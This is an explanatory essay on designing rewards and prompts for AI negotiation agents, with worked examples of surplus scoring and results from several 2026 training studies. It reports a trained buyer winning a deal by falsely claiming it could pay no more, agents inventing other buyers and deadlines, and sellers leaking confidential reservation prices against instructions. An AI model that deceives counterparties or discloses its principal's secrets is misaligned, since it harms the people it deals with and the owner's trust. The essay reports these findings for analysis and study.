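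In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches for a seller with three products and three buyers, each of whom buys at most one product. They add up the dollars earned above cost and divide by what the seller would earn if every product sold at its list price. A good price on a cheap keyboard therefore can't make up for a poor one on a bicycle, as it can in an average of percentages.

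In a simulation, the training code can use the counterpart's limit to calculate the agent's share of the surplus after the negotiation ends, without showing the agent that limit. Liu and colleagues did this with their buyer. Tabacof and Joglekar didn't need the counterpart's limit because they scored contracts on a scale from the worst possible for their seller to the best possible. Each contract covered seven to ten issues, such as price and service terms, which the seller weighted by their importance to it. The seller usually can't reach the top of that scale because the buyer has its own interests, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the seller captured 60% of the surplus.

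### What no deal is worth

By definition, an owner with a $200 limit is equally happy to sell the bicycle at $200 or keep it. Ending without a deal should therefore score the same as a sale at the limit, which is 0 in all three formulas, ignoring the composite's first three terms. If the owner would rather take $180 than list the bicycle again, the limit should be $180.

A penalty for no deal has the same effect on bargaining as lowering the limit. Suppose a buyer offers $230, and a counter at $250 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise ends the talks. With surplus share as the reward, accepting scores 0.30 and countering scores 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35 on average, so the agent counters. If no deal scores −0.3, the average for countering falls to 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.26, and the agent accepts.

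In general, the earlier condition for countering becomes

*a*(*q* − *p*) > *c*(*p* − *s* + *λW*)

where *λ* is the penalty for no deal and *W* is the width of the zone in dollars. With a penalty of 0.3 and a $100 zone, the agent bargains as if the owner's limit were $170.

Tabacof and Joglekar score no deal at −0.3, deliberately below the worst possible contract, so their seller always does better by agreeing to something. This suits an agent that must close a deal, but someone selling a bicycle can choose to keep it. If the possible prices ran from $100 to $350, the same scale would give a sale at $190 a score of 0.36, well above no deal, even if the owner would rather keep the bicycle than sell at that price.

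*EmoDistill* (2026), which trains agents to choose the emotions they express while negotiating, uses a larger gap of 4, adding 2 to the reward for an agreement and deducting 2 for a breakdown. It also credits the agent for each round in which the counterpart concedes more than the agent does, measuring both concessions against the initial distance between the opening position and the agent's target. If every round had a weight of 1, a counterpart that closed the whole distance alone would add 1 to the agent's score, so the agent would have much more to gain from avoiding a breakdown than from a better price.

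### Penalising a breach

A deal that breaches the user's limit should score less than no deal. Otherwise, the agent can't learn to walk away from a bad offer.

In a no-deal case, six rollouts might walk away and two sell below the owner's limit. If a breach scores −1 and no deal scores 0, GRPO gives each breach an advantage of −1.73 and each walk-away +0.58. Under the composite reward, all eight can score 1.50, so the model learns nothing about the limit. Bergemann and colleagues identified this problem after training their models. They propose an explicit penalty for breaches and a staged schedule that teaches the model to respect its limit before rewarding it for surplus.

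A developer could instead let the score fall linearly below the limit, so that a sale at $199 scores −0.01 and a sale at $190 scores −0.10. This reflects the owner's loss, but it scores a small breach almost the same as walking away. A flat −1 creates a clear drop at the limit but treats a $1 breach like a $50 one. A penalty of −1 minus the size of the breach would keep the drop and discourage larger breaches more.

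The penalty should also cover offers that the buyer refuses, as it does in the multi-buyer formula.

Giving formatting errors the same −1 encourages an unreliable model to settle early, even without a time penalty. Suppose the agent garbles 2% of its messages and could accept $250 now, for a score of 0.50. An extra round of bargaining has a 2% chance of turning that 0.50 into −1, an average loss of 0.03, or $3 on the bicycle. A smaller penalty for formatting errors would reduce this pressure.

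### Charging for time

Neither of Liu and colleagues' first two formulas penalizes delay, but their simulators limit the number of messages. In *Learning to Sell*, the seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. Delay still hurts the seller, because each message sent to a stubborn buyer leaves fewer for the others.

When a real user waits, the charge should reflect what the wait costs. If storing the bicycle costs the owner $2 a day, the developer can subtract $2 a day from the surplus before converting it to a share. The charge has to apply to failed talks too, because the owner pays for storage either way. After three days, accepting $205 leaves the owner with −$1 (a $5 surplus minus $6 for storage), and failing to reach a deal leaves −$6. If the charge applied only to completed deals, the agent would score −$1 for the sale and $0 for no deal, so it would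 wrongly walk away.

A discount factor can bring the reward for a late deal close to zero but never below it. For the same delay, it also takes more off a large surplus than a small one, which suits an owner who is waiting for the money but not one who is paying for storage.

The agent's apparent impatience can also affect how the other side bargains. Liang and Xu distinguish the user's real cost of delay from the patience that a developer writes into the agent's prompt. In their experiment, both sides knew each other's discount factors. The experimental design could explain part of the variation in how agents split the surplus, and the discount factors accounted for 90% of that part. A developer can therefore use the user's real storage cost in the reward and still have the agent present itself as patient. Exaggerating that cost to get quicker deals would teach the agent to give up money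 the user was willing to wait for.

### Straight lines, caps and curves

With a linear reward, raising the price from $205 to $206 adds as much to the score as raising it from $279 to $280. An agent that maximises its average score therefore also maximises the owner's average surplus. This suits a company that sells thousands of bicycles, because good and bad results even out.

Capping the reward removes the agent's incentive to push for more than a certain price. The multi-buyer formula caps the score for a deal so that it stays between 0 and 1. In that training set-up, one of the three buyers always had a limit between 100% and 115% of the list price. For a bicycle listed at $350, such a buyer might pay up to $402.50, but the agent would get no extra reward for selling above $350. Many owners may accept that, since buyers rarely expect to pay more than the advertised price.

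The cap also limits the damage from a recording error. Suppose the eight earlier rollouts close at prices from $205 to $280, but the software records the $280 sale as $2,800. Without a cap, GRPO gives the $205 sale an advantage of −0.40 and the $260 sale −0.34, so it discourages both almost equally. With a cap at $350, the $205 sale gets −0.82 and the $260 sale gets +0.42.

A concave reward increases less with each further dollar. The square root of the surplus share, for example, gives 0.22 for $205, 0.71 for $250 and 0.89 for $280. Suppose a buyer offers $250, and a counter at $290 has a 60% chance of success and otherwise ends the talks. Countering has the higher expected reward under the linear version, at 0.54 against 0.50 for accepting, but the lower one under the square root, at 0.57 against 0.71. An owner who needs the money from one particular sale might prefer this caution, while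 a large seller would earn less on average.

The square root is the surplus share raised to the power 0.5. Smaller powers bend the curve further and bring the reward closer to the binary criterion. At a power of 0.1, the scores are 0.74 for $205, 0.93 for $250 and 0.98 for $280. At a power near zero, every sale above the limit scores close to 1. A developer who lowers the power too far to prevent risky bargaining will bring back the problem of cheap sales.

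### The limit as a constraint and surplus as the slope

The two goals, respecting the limit and getting a good price, fit into one formula:

- −1 if the agent offers or accepts a price below *s*
- 0 if the talks end without a deal
- (*P* − *s*)/*W* if a deal closes at a price *P* of at least *s*

*W* sets the scale. Making *W* the width of the zone of possible agreement gives the adapted buyer formula, and making it the gap between the owner's limit and the list price gives the multi-buyer formula without its cap. This form keeps the pass-or-fail test at $200, but the score for passing rises with the price instead of being fixed.

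Adding surplus to the binary reward, so that a sale at $205 scores 1.05 and a sale at $280 scores 1.80, creates a different incentive from rewarding surplus alone, because an agent that loses a deal also loses the extra 1. Suppose the buyer offers $230 and the agent could counter at $250 with a 70% chance of success. Accepting scores 1.30 and countering scores 0.7 × 1.50 = 1.05 on average, so the agent accepts, although countering would earn the owner $5 more on average. With GRPO, the bonus of 1 for closing has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for no deal, because subtracting 1 from every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages.

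A reward can only make breaches less likely. To rule them out, the developer also needs software that checks each price before the agent can send or accept it. This check should run when the agent works for real users. During training, the agent still needs to receive the penalty when it tries to breach the limit. If the software silently replaced a $190 offer with $200 and scored the result as normal, the model would learn to rely on the correction.

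### When the counterpart's limit is unknown

GRPO compares rollouts from one starting point, which isn't possible in live sales because a developer can't ask a real buyer to bargain over the same bicycle eight times. Results have to come from different buyers and often different bicycles. The surplus in dollars above the owner's limit still correctly measures what the owner gained, but it depends on both the agent's skill and the buyer's eagerness. Estimates of the attainable price can help separate the two, though each estimate has its own error.

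The list price is the easiest estimate of a buyer's limit to obtain, but a single sale's score based on it is a poor measure of how well the agent bargained. Suppose the seller will accept no less than $200, and the agent sells to two buyers for $215 each. If one buyer would have paid up to $220 and the other up to $300, the agent captured 75% of the surplus in the first sale and only 15% in the second. When the $350 list price is used in place of the buyers' limits, both sales score 10%.

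Comparable sales give a better idea of the local market. Suppose the owner's limit is $200 and five similar bicycles sold for $220, $240, $250, $260 and $280. Their average is $250, with a standard error of about $10, so the typical price could easily be $240 or $260. If the developer divides the agent's surplus by the comparable surplus, a sale at $280 scores 80/50 = 1.6. The score should have been 2.0 if the true typical price is $240, or 1.33 if it is $260. The error grows as the typical price approaches the owner's limit. If similar bicycles sold for $210, the same sale would score 8.

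Subtracting the typical price is more stable, since an error of $10 in that price moves the score by only $10. But the developer must subtract it from failed negotiations too. If a sale scores *P* − $250 and no deal scores 0, the agent will refuse $240, because a sale at that price scores −$10, and the owner will lose $40. If no deal instead scores $200 − $250 = −$50, the agent will prefer the sale. Subtracting the same price from every outcome leaves the best bargaining strategy unchanged, as long as that price is set before the negotiation and the agent can't influence it.

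Random errors average out over many sales. If each estimate is off by about $20 in a random direction, the average over 400 bicycles will be off by only about $1. A consistent error remains however many sales the developer collects. Comparable sales leave out bicycles that nobody bought, so they tend to overstate what an average listing would fetch. They also may not account for rust or a worn chain, so an agent that sold a damaged bicycle at a fair price would appear to have bargained badly. A consistent error does less harm when comparing two agents on similar bicycles, because it affects both scores equally.

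An agent that buys needs an estimate of the seller's lowest price. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu and colleagues set each product's cost to the lowest price it had ever sold for on Amazon. This works in a simulation because the rules make that number the seller's limit, but a real shop may have reached its lowest price in a clearance sale that it won't repeat.

Suppose a user will pay up to $350 for a new bicycle. Its lowest recorded price is $220, but the shop now won't sell it for less than $260. An agent that buys it for $265 captures 94% of the available surplus, but a reward calculated from the recorded price would score the purchase at only 65%. If the shop would now accept $200, a purchase at $220 would score 100% while capturing only 87% of the surplus.

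## What happened when models were trained on surplus

The clearest success for a surplus reward so far is the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on its share of the surplus. Before training, it closed 73% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible and kept 24% of the surplus on the deals it closed. After training, it closed 92% and kept 84%. If a buyer would pay up to $300 for a bicycle and the owner would accept as little as $200, those shares correspond to a price of about $276 before training and about $216 after.

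Other training runs had mixed results. Bergemann and colleagues' models captured a smaller share of the surplus after reinforcement learning than before it. Two sellers that Liu's group trained later in 2026 earned more than much larger untrained models but sometimes closed fewer deals.

### How the buyer learned to open low

Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model, to act as the buyer. A second copy of the same model played the seller. Software intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its cost or broke the message format, so the buyer couldn't earn rewards from the seller's mistakes. The items came from a dataset of 930 Amazon products, and the researchers used 802 for training and kept 128 for testing.

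In each training iteration, the buyer bargained eight times over each of 64 products and could send up to six messages per negotiation. Sixty iterations produced about 31,000 negotiations. Liu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so the training had no term that penalised the buyer for moving away from its original behaviour.

The buyer went through four phases: ever lower opening offers, a deadlock, somewhat higher offers, and then low offers again, this time with a deal rate of about 90%. In the first 12 iterations, it also nearly stopped offering more than its budget. During the deadlock, from iteration 12 to 20, conversations were longest, and the average reward stayed flat because a few very cheap purchases offset many rewards of zero.

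Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. They didn't test the same sequence of offers with neutral wording, so the buyer may instead have learned better timing and better-sized concessions.

They then tested the buyer and a range of untrained models on the 128 held-out products, four times each, against the original seller:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Surplus share | Negotiations with an offer above budget |
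|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.766 | 92.0% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Same model, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 24% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 44% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 91.8% | 33% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.112 | 79.3% | 17% | 2.3% |

The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 would get nearly the same pass-or-fail score, since their deal rates differ by 0.2 percentage points. But given their surplus shares, their average prices for the bicycle would differ by about $40.

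Most of the improvement from training came from better prices rather than more deals. Before training, the buyer captured about 18% of the surplus (a 73.4% deal rate × a 24% surplus share). Raising only the deal rate would have brought capture to 22%, and raising only the surplus share would have brought it to 62%. Training raised both, and capture reached 77%. The untrained buyer's average reward was far below its capture mainly because it exceeded its budget in about one negotiation in ten, which lowered the average by about 0.10.

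### The same bottle of cologne, before and after

Liu and colleagues published transcripts of both versions of the buyer bargaining over the cologne with a $70 list price. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer went straight from $50 to $56, and its notes, which the seller couldn't see, help explain why. It mistakenly wrote that the seller's $60 was within its $56 budget, and said it was aiming to settle near $56. It then told the seller that $56 was its "max budget", and the seller accepted.

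The buyer had treated its spending limit as a goal, although the prompt from Liu and colleagues described the task as spending as little money as possible, "not just reaching your budget".

The trained buyer had the same instructions and opened at $10. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and they agreed on $30 after the buyer falsely claimed it could go no higher. The trained buyer kept 79% of the surplus, compared with none before training.

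This seller was also easy to beat. In its first reply to the $10 offer, it went $40 below the list price and called that its lowest price, though its real cost was lower. A buyer that trains against such a seller thousands of times may learn how that particular seller concedes, so its results against other sellers are more informative.

### Sellers the buyer had not met

GPT-5.4 was a much tougher seller. Liu and colleagues also changed the original seller's prompt to make it beg for a higher price, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 as a buyer, the strongest untrained model in the main test:

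| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Trained buyer: deal rate | GPT-5.4 as buyer: reward | GPT-5.4 as buyer: deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.402 | 91.8% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 76.6% | 0.380 | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73.2% | 0.227 | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40.0% | 0.026 | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0.182 | 91.4% |

The table uses the paper's detailed results. The main text reports lower rewards for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers (0.126 and −0.001), but the trained buyer leads with either set of figures.

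When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer earned more than twice the reward that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. However, the trained buyer failed to close a quarter of the possible deals, compared with about one in eleven for GPT-5.4. A pass-or-fail criterion would therefore rank the trained buyer well below GPT-5.4, even though the surplus-based reward ranks it higher.

The paper also lists 0.408 as the trained buyer's surplus share on closed deals in this test. That can't be right if the buyer closed a deal in only 75% of negotiations and averaged 0.408 over all of them, because failed negotiations score zero. The implied share on closed deals is about 0.54, compared with about 0.20 for GPT-5.4.

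Whether a user should prefer the trained buyer depends on what a failed negotiation costs beyond the lost surplus, such as an afternoon the user might have to spend finding another seller. If that extra cost is *k* times the width of the zone, the trained buyer's average result is 0.408 − 0.25*k* and GPT-5.4's is 0.182 − 0.086*k*. The two are equal when *k* is about 1.4. With a $100 zone, the trained buyer is the better choice unless each failure costs the user more than about $140 beyond the lost surplus. A failure could cost that much if the user needs a replacement part for a stopped production line, but it rarely would for a second-hand bicycle.

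### Imitation raised the share and reinforcement learning lowered it

Bergemann and colleagues ran a smaller training pilot with two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the models learned to imitate synthetic negotiations in which AI models had played both sides. In the second stage, they bargained against a fixed commercial model and learned from the composite reward, which adds surplus share to points for correct commands and consistent offers.

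Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but reduced the gain in share. Bergemann and colleagues say the two stages conflict because imitation teaches the model to hold out for good terms, while reinforcement learning teaches it to close deals.

After imitation training, the models' share of the surplus also varied less between cheap and expensive items, including against opponents that were absent from training. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to scale their offers to an item's value, rather than memorising prices from the examples. The best models in their tournament had been similarly consistent.

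A lower surplus share does not by itself mean that the second stage made the models worse. These invented figures show two ways it could have gone:

| Stage | Deal rate | Surplus share | Overall surplus capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| After imitation | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| After reinforcement learning, mild loss of share | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| After reinforcement learning, severe loss of share | 90% | 22% | 20% |

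In both cases, the deal rate rises and the user's share of the surplus falls, which fits the pattern that Bergemann and colleagues describe. Users end up better off than after imitation in the mild case, but lose most of what imitation gained in the severe one. The outcome for each model, role and opponent depends on the deal rate multiplied by the share.

By the same arithmetic, if the share exactly doubles in the imitation stage, overall capture rises as long as the model keeps more than half its former deal rate. An agent that used to close 80% of possible deals could close only 41% and still earn more for its users.

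### Does the missing penalty explain the lower share?

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which can give the same score for walking away as for accepting a loss. This is a good explanation of why models breach the limit, because they never learn to refuse a bad deal.

The penalty for breaches doesn't directly explain the lower surplus share. When a deal is possible, a sale at $280 earns 0.30 more than a sale at $250, both under surplus share alone and under the composite reward, which adds the penalty. So something else must have made the models settle for less.

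Imitation may have taught the models to hold out too long. Suppose an agent insists on $280 for the bicycle, which would give it 80% of the surplus, and closes a deal 40% of the time. It captures 32% of the surplus on average. If it asked for $250 instead, it would get 50% of the surplus and close 80% of the time, capturing 40% on average. Training on surplus should then lower its price, because the reward counts failed talks as zero. The owner would earn more on average, even though the agent would win a smaller share of the surplus in each deal.

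The mix of deals may also have changed. If an agent closes 60 of 100 negotiations at an average share of 60%, and training lets it close 30 harder ones at 20%, its average share falls to about 47%. It still earns as much on the original 60 deals, and its overall capture rises from 36% to 42%.

The missing penalty could still have contributed if habits learned in some cases carried over to others. When a deal is possible, closing at an acceptable price always scores better than failing. The model should learn the opposite from no-deal cases, but under this reward it learns nothing from them. A model that learns to close more readily everywhere may concede too much even to an eager buyer. If this happened, overall capture would fall and breaches in no-deal cases would increase. If the models had simply been holding out too long, capture would have risen.

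Liu and colleagues' buyer did face a penalty, and its surplus share rose during training. That fits Bergemann and colleagues' explanation, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Liu's buyer was a larger model, had no imitation stage and started out paying close to its limit, so it had much more room to negotiate a lower price. The same surplus reward can raise the share of a model that concedes too easily and lower the share of one that holds out too long.

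Bergemann and colleagues recommend training against a variety of opponents, in addition to using a penalty and a staged schedule. A model that faces only one counterpart can learn the price at which that counterpart usually concedes, which may be the wrong price for others.

### A seller with three buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter base model as a seller. Its three buyers were frozen copies of the trained buyer from their earlier study, so the seller faced opponents that already bargained hard. One buyer's budget was 40% to 55% of the list price, another's was 65% to 80%, and the third's was 100% to 115%. The seller didn't know which buyer had which budget. All three buyers had to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, and the seller had seven messages to divide among them.

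At the start of training, the seller went below its own cost in about a quarter of negotiations, but by step 12 it almost never did. Between steps 12 and 30, the deal rate rose from about 46% to 62%, but prices stayed close to cost and the seller talked to fewer buyers. It mostly sold to whichever buyer was nearest to agreeing.

Prices rose only after step 30. By step 72, the seller was earning about 68% of the range between its cost and the list price on each deal, and making about 97% of its deals with the buyer who had the largest budget. It had learned to quote the list price to several buyers, see who raised their offer, and spend its remaining messages on that buyer.

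The seller at step 30 looks much like one trained on a pass-or-fail reward. It rarely breached its limit and closed more deals than before, but earned little on each. A binary reward would already have given each of those deals the maximum score, but the surplus reward scored them far below its maximum, and the seller's scores rose with later training.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the change with a stroller organiser that cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The untrained seller talked to only one buyer and accepted $19.00, although another buyer had a budget of $40.11. In a separate run with newly drawn budgets, the trained seller quoted $34.99 to all three buyers and sold for $32.50 to one who could have paid $38.37. It kept 70% of the surplus available with that buyer.

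The researchers then compared the seller with untrained models, both in the training set-up with new products and in a changed market. The changed market had five buyers and nine messages, and budgets ranged from 40% to 115% of the list price. The buyers came from three stages of the earlier buyer's training and chose their own opening offers. In this table, the share is measured against the list price and covers only closed deals.

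| Seller | Training set-up: reward | Share | Deal rate | Changed market: reward | Share | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.580 | 70% | 82.8% | 0.540 | 77% | 70.7% |
| Same model, untrained | −0.151 | 5% | 35.5% | 0.059 | 19% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 18% | 68.0% | 0.400 | 42% | 95.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 0.077 | 13% | 63.8% | 0.300 | 31% | 96.0% |

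Every seller's prompt included the reward formula, so the untrained models had also been told that a higher price meant a higher reward. In the training setup, GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers but sold to the one with the largest budget in only 38% of its deals, little better than the 33% expected by chance.

The trained seller's lead shrank in the changed market, from nearly five times GPT-5.1's reward to about 1.35 times. Liu and colleagues point out that the buyers' opening offers now revealed more. The highest offer came from the buyer with the largest budget 64% of the time, so an untrained model could do well by following it. The trained seller found the buyer with the largest budget in 71% of its deals. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning did so in 69%, while contacting barely more than one buyer on average. The trained seller's remaining advantage therefore came mostly from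 holding out for a better price.

Liu and colleagues call this "strategic selectivity" because the seller walked away from low-value deals. Part of this behavior may be a habit from training, where one of the three buyers could always pay the full list price, so holding out near that price was always reasonable. In the market with five buyers, whose budgets were drawn evenly from between 40% and 115% of the list price, there is about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that no buyer can pay the full price. The seller failed to close 29% of its negotiations there, while GPT-5.1 failed to close only 5%, so most of the seller's failures must have been avoidable.

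The extra failures matter less if the user loses only time. The trained seller stays ahead of GPT-5.1 unless each failure costs the user more than about 57% of the gap between their limit and the list price. For a bicycle with a $200 limit and a $350 list price, that is about $86. Someone who has to clear out a flat by the end of the month might reasonably prefer GPT-5.1.

### Three products to sell at once

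For the harder task in *Learning to Sell*, Liu and colleagues collected 6,500 Amazon products in 1,300 groups of close substitutes, such as electric guitars or food processors. Each buyer takes only one of the three products on offer, so even a profitable early sale can be a mistake, because the buyer might have paid far more for another product.

In this table, the share is calculated over the whole catalogue, so unsold products count as zero. Both the share and the fraction sold exclude negotiations that ended in a rule violation, such as quoting a price below cost or offering a product that was no longer available.

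| Seller | Reward | Share of catalogue profit at list prices | Products sold | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.407 | 42.5% | 64.7% | 1.3% |
| Same model, untrained | −0.329 | 18.4% | 66.2% | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 0.379 | 37.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, thinking | 0.369 | 39.2% | 73.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.309 | 31.5% | 78.1% | 0.4% |

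About two thirds of the rise in reward came from breaking the rules less often. If the untrained model had cut its violations to 1.3% but sold no better, its reward would have gone from −0.329 to about 0.17. Better selling accounts for the rest of the rise, to 0.407. A developer who looked only at the reward curve would overestimate how much the model had learned about bargaining.

The trained seller's lead over the best untrained models is also small here. For every $100 of profit the products would bring in at list prices, it earns about $3 more than Kimi K2.6. But it is a much smaller model, and it earns its profit in a different way. GPT-5.4 sold the most products but earned the least of the four leading sellers, so a developer who chose among them by deal rate would have picked the least profitable one.

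Liu and colleagues also tested their seller in six changed markets. The first had more buyers, products and messages. The second had these changes too, but sold musical instruments, a category new to the seller, with a median list price of $165 instead of $44. Two others had unequal numbers of buyers and products. In the fifth, some products were worth more to every buyer, and in the sixth, some buyers would pay more for every product. The researchers report that the seller's strategies carried over to the new market structures and price ranges.

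The buyers in all six tests again came from three stages of one model's training. The tests show whether the seller can cope with different goods and budgets, but they are weak evidence of how it would do against people, who may take offence at a high opening price or stop replying.

### What the runs suggest about a deal-only reward

None of the four papers' main experiments include a model trained only to close acceptable deals, but how the models changed during training offers some indirect evidence.

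The multi-product seller learned to refuse poor offers, so its deal rate fell over the first 20 steps. By the end of training, the deal rate was slightly lower than at the start, but the seller's share of the available profit had more than doubled. A reward for deals alone would have discouraged both this change and the single-product buyer's low opening offers.

The multi-buyer run is harder to interpret. Prices began to rise after step 30, but the deal rate also rose, from about 62% during training to 83% in the final test. Finding the buyer with the most money helps a seller close deals as well as raise prices. A pass-or-fail reward might therefore have taught some of the same searching, but it would have given the seller no reason to ask that buyer for $32.50 instead of $19.

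### What to watch during training

The single-product buyer went through a deadlock in which its reward stopped rising for about eight iterations, or roughly 4,000 negotiations. A developer who stopped training then would have kept one of the worst versions of the model and might have concluded that surplus rewards don't work. The average reward looks the same in a deadlock as it does when a model has finished learning, but falling deal rates, longer conversations and more extreme opening offers can reveal the difference.

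Some deadlocks may not resolve themselves, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight rollouts fail. The chance of this grows quickly as the deal rate falls:

| Chance that one rollout closes | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 2% | 85% |

A developer should therefore log the fraction of groups with no deal. If that fraction keeps climbing, the model is losing the examples it needs to recover. Going back to an earlier version of the model and adding cases with a wider zone of possible agreement would give its low offers a better chance of ending in a deal.

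The developer should look at deal rate and surplus share together, because either can mislead on its own. For example, the multi-buyer seller's deal rate rose for 18 steps while the seller earned almost nothing per sale. The developer should keep the version that captures the most surplus overall on a fixed set of held-out cases.

Some of those held-out cases should use a counterpart that the model did not train against. The single-product buyer closed 92% of deals with the seller it trained against, but 75% with GPT-5.4. The training curves could not have shown this drop.

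In Liu and colleagues' single-product study, the average reward in no-deal cases, which were charted separately, started at −0.438 and rose towards zero as the buyer learned not to overpay. This would barely have changed the overall average, because no-deal cases were probably only a few percent of the negotiations, judging by the untrained buyer's overall reward and its separate scores. If they made up 3%, removing that whole loss would have raised the overall average by about 0.013.

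The test is also weak, because three percent of 128 products is about four, too few to establish that a buyer reliably walks away. The multi-buyer seller had even less practice at walking away, because every market in its training included a buyer who could pay more than the seller's cost. It learned to turn down individual buyers but never had to leave a market without a sale.

The developer should also record how each no-deal negotiation ended. Liu and colleagues' buyer scored zero whether it walked away or kept haggling until its messages ran out, and its conversations in no-deal cases stayed long even late in training. A user waiting for an answer would rather the agent left after two messages than six.

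## Getting better deals by instruction, without retraining

Someone who sells a bicycle through a ready-made agent can't retrain its model, but still chooses which prices to tell the agent, what to count as success and which moves to forbid. A company that deploys an agent makes the same choices in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

### Sample wording for the bicycle sale

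Suppose the owner has listed the bicycle at $350, would accept $200, and knows that similar bicycles sell for up to $300. The instructions could look like this, with the reasoning after each line:

1. *"Your score is the sale price minus $200. No sale scores 0."* Unlike "sell it for at least $200", this gives the agent a reason to prefer $280 to $205. A buyer prompt in *TERMS-Bench* sets the same kind of objective: the reservation price minus the deal price, or zero without a deal.
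2. *"Never offer or accept less than $200. If the buyer won't reach $200, end the conversation."* The score alone makes a sale at $199 only a dollar worse than no sale, so the limit needs its own line. The second sentence is for agents that don't know when to stop. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that weaker buyer agents often kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until they ran out of rounds.
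3. *"Aim for $280. This is a goal, not a limit, and any price above $200 is better than no sale."* Without the second half, the agent might refuse $250. To choose the target, the owner can adapt a rule from Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, a system that coaches people in negotiation. It advises buyers to aim for the cheapest third of the range between the lowest market price and their own limit. For this seller, the equivalent is the top third of the range from $200 to $300, or about $267 to $300.
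4. *"Hold the listed price of $350 until the buyer makes an offer."* Opening prices have a strong influence on language models. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on what each side valued. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers paid less on average when they named the first price.
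5. *"Make at least one counteroffer before you accept, unless the buyer offers $280 or more."* This prevents an instant sale at $205. The exception protects good offers. If a buyer opens at $290, and a counter at $300 has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending the talks, countering gains $5 on average and loses $9. An owner in a hurry might add an exception for final offers, although buyers sometimes bluff about those.
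6. *"Don't tell the buyer the $200, the $280 or why I'm selling."* An agent may break this rule. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers run by several small OpenAI models often disclosed their reservation price early, against instructions.
7. *"Don't invent other buyers or deadlines."* Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, recorded agents doing this in games that had no other buyers. They found no correlation between such misconduct and the agents' payouts, so the owner probably gives up little by forbidding it.

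Personal details can also help the other side, even if the agent never repeats them. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested buyer agents shopping for headphones for consumers who were willing to pay between $50 and $500. Some agents received a description of the consumer with no price in it, and others received a confidential dollar limit. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay. For every extra dollar the consumer was willing to pay, the estimate rose by $1.00 when the agent had the description and by $0.21 when it had the limit.

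Deleting the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts barely helped, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still reflected them. Alavi and Nozari conclude that a confidentiality instruction can't prevent this leak. They studied only buyers, and the model that read the transcripts didn't set prices. Still, someone selling a bicycle before moving abroad on Friday should probably leave the move out of the prompt unless the agent needs to know about it to arrange collection.

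Nobody appears to have tested these seven lines together. A surplus objective often has little effect by itself. Liu and colleagues' untrained buyer had instructions to spend as little as possible but still went straight to its $56 limit. Most models given Microsoft's defensive prompt still paid close to their limits.

### Buyers with bigger budgets got smaller discounts

Zhu and colleagues tested how the limit itself affects a buyer. They had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Each model took both roles, buyer and seller, against every other model and against a copy of itself, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation. Both sides were given the list price, and the seller was also given a wholesale cost estimated by GPT-4o. The buyer was told to get the lowest possible price and stay within its budget.

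The researchers repeated each purchase with five budgets. For a Toyota Camry in their dataset, the budgets work out as follows:

| Budget rule | Budget for the Camry | Smallest discount the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of list price | $32,394 | none |
| List price | $26,995 | none |
| Midpoint of list price and wholesale cost | $24,296 | 10% |
| Wholesale cost | $21,596 | 20% |
| 80% of wholesale cost | $17,277 | 36% |

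Average discounts shrank as budgets grew, and the largest and smallest differed by nearly nine percentage points. Zhu and colleagues noticed that buyers with a budget at or above the list price tended to accept as soon as the seller's price fell within that budget, while buyers with less money bargained harder.

Part of the gap may come from the budget limit rather than from effort. A buyer with $21,596 can't accept $25,000 for the Camry, so it has to get a larger discount or leave. The fairest comparison is between the two largest budgets, since buyers with either one can accept any discount, however small. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many rounds buyers took at each budget, so their claim that richer buyers settled sooner relies on their interpretation of how the agents behaved.

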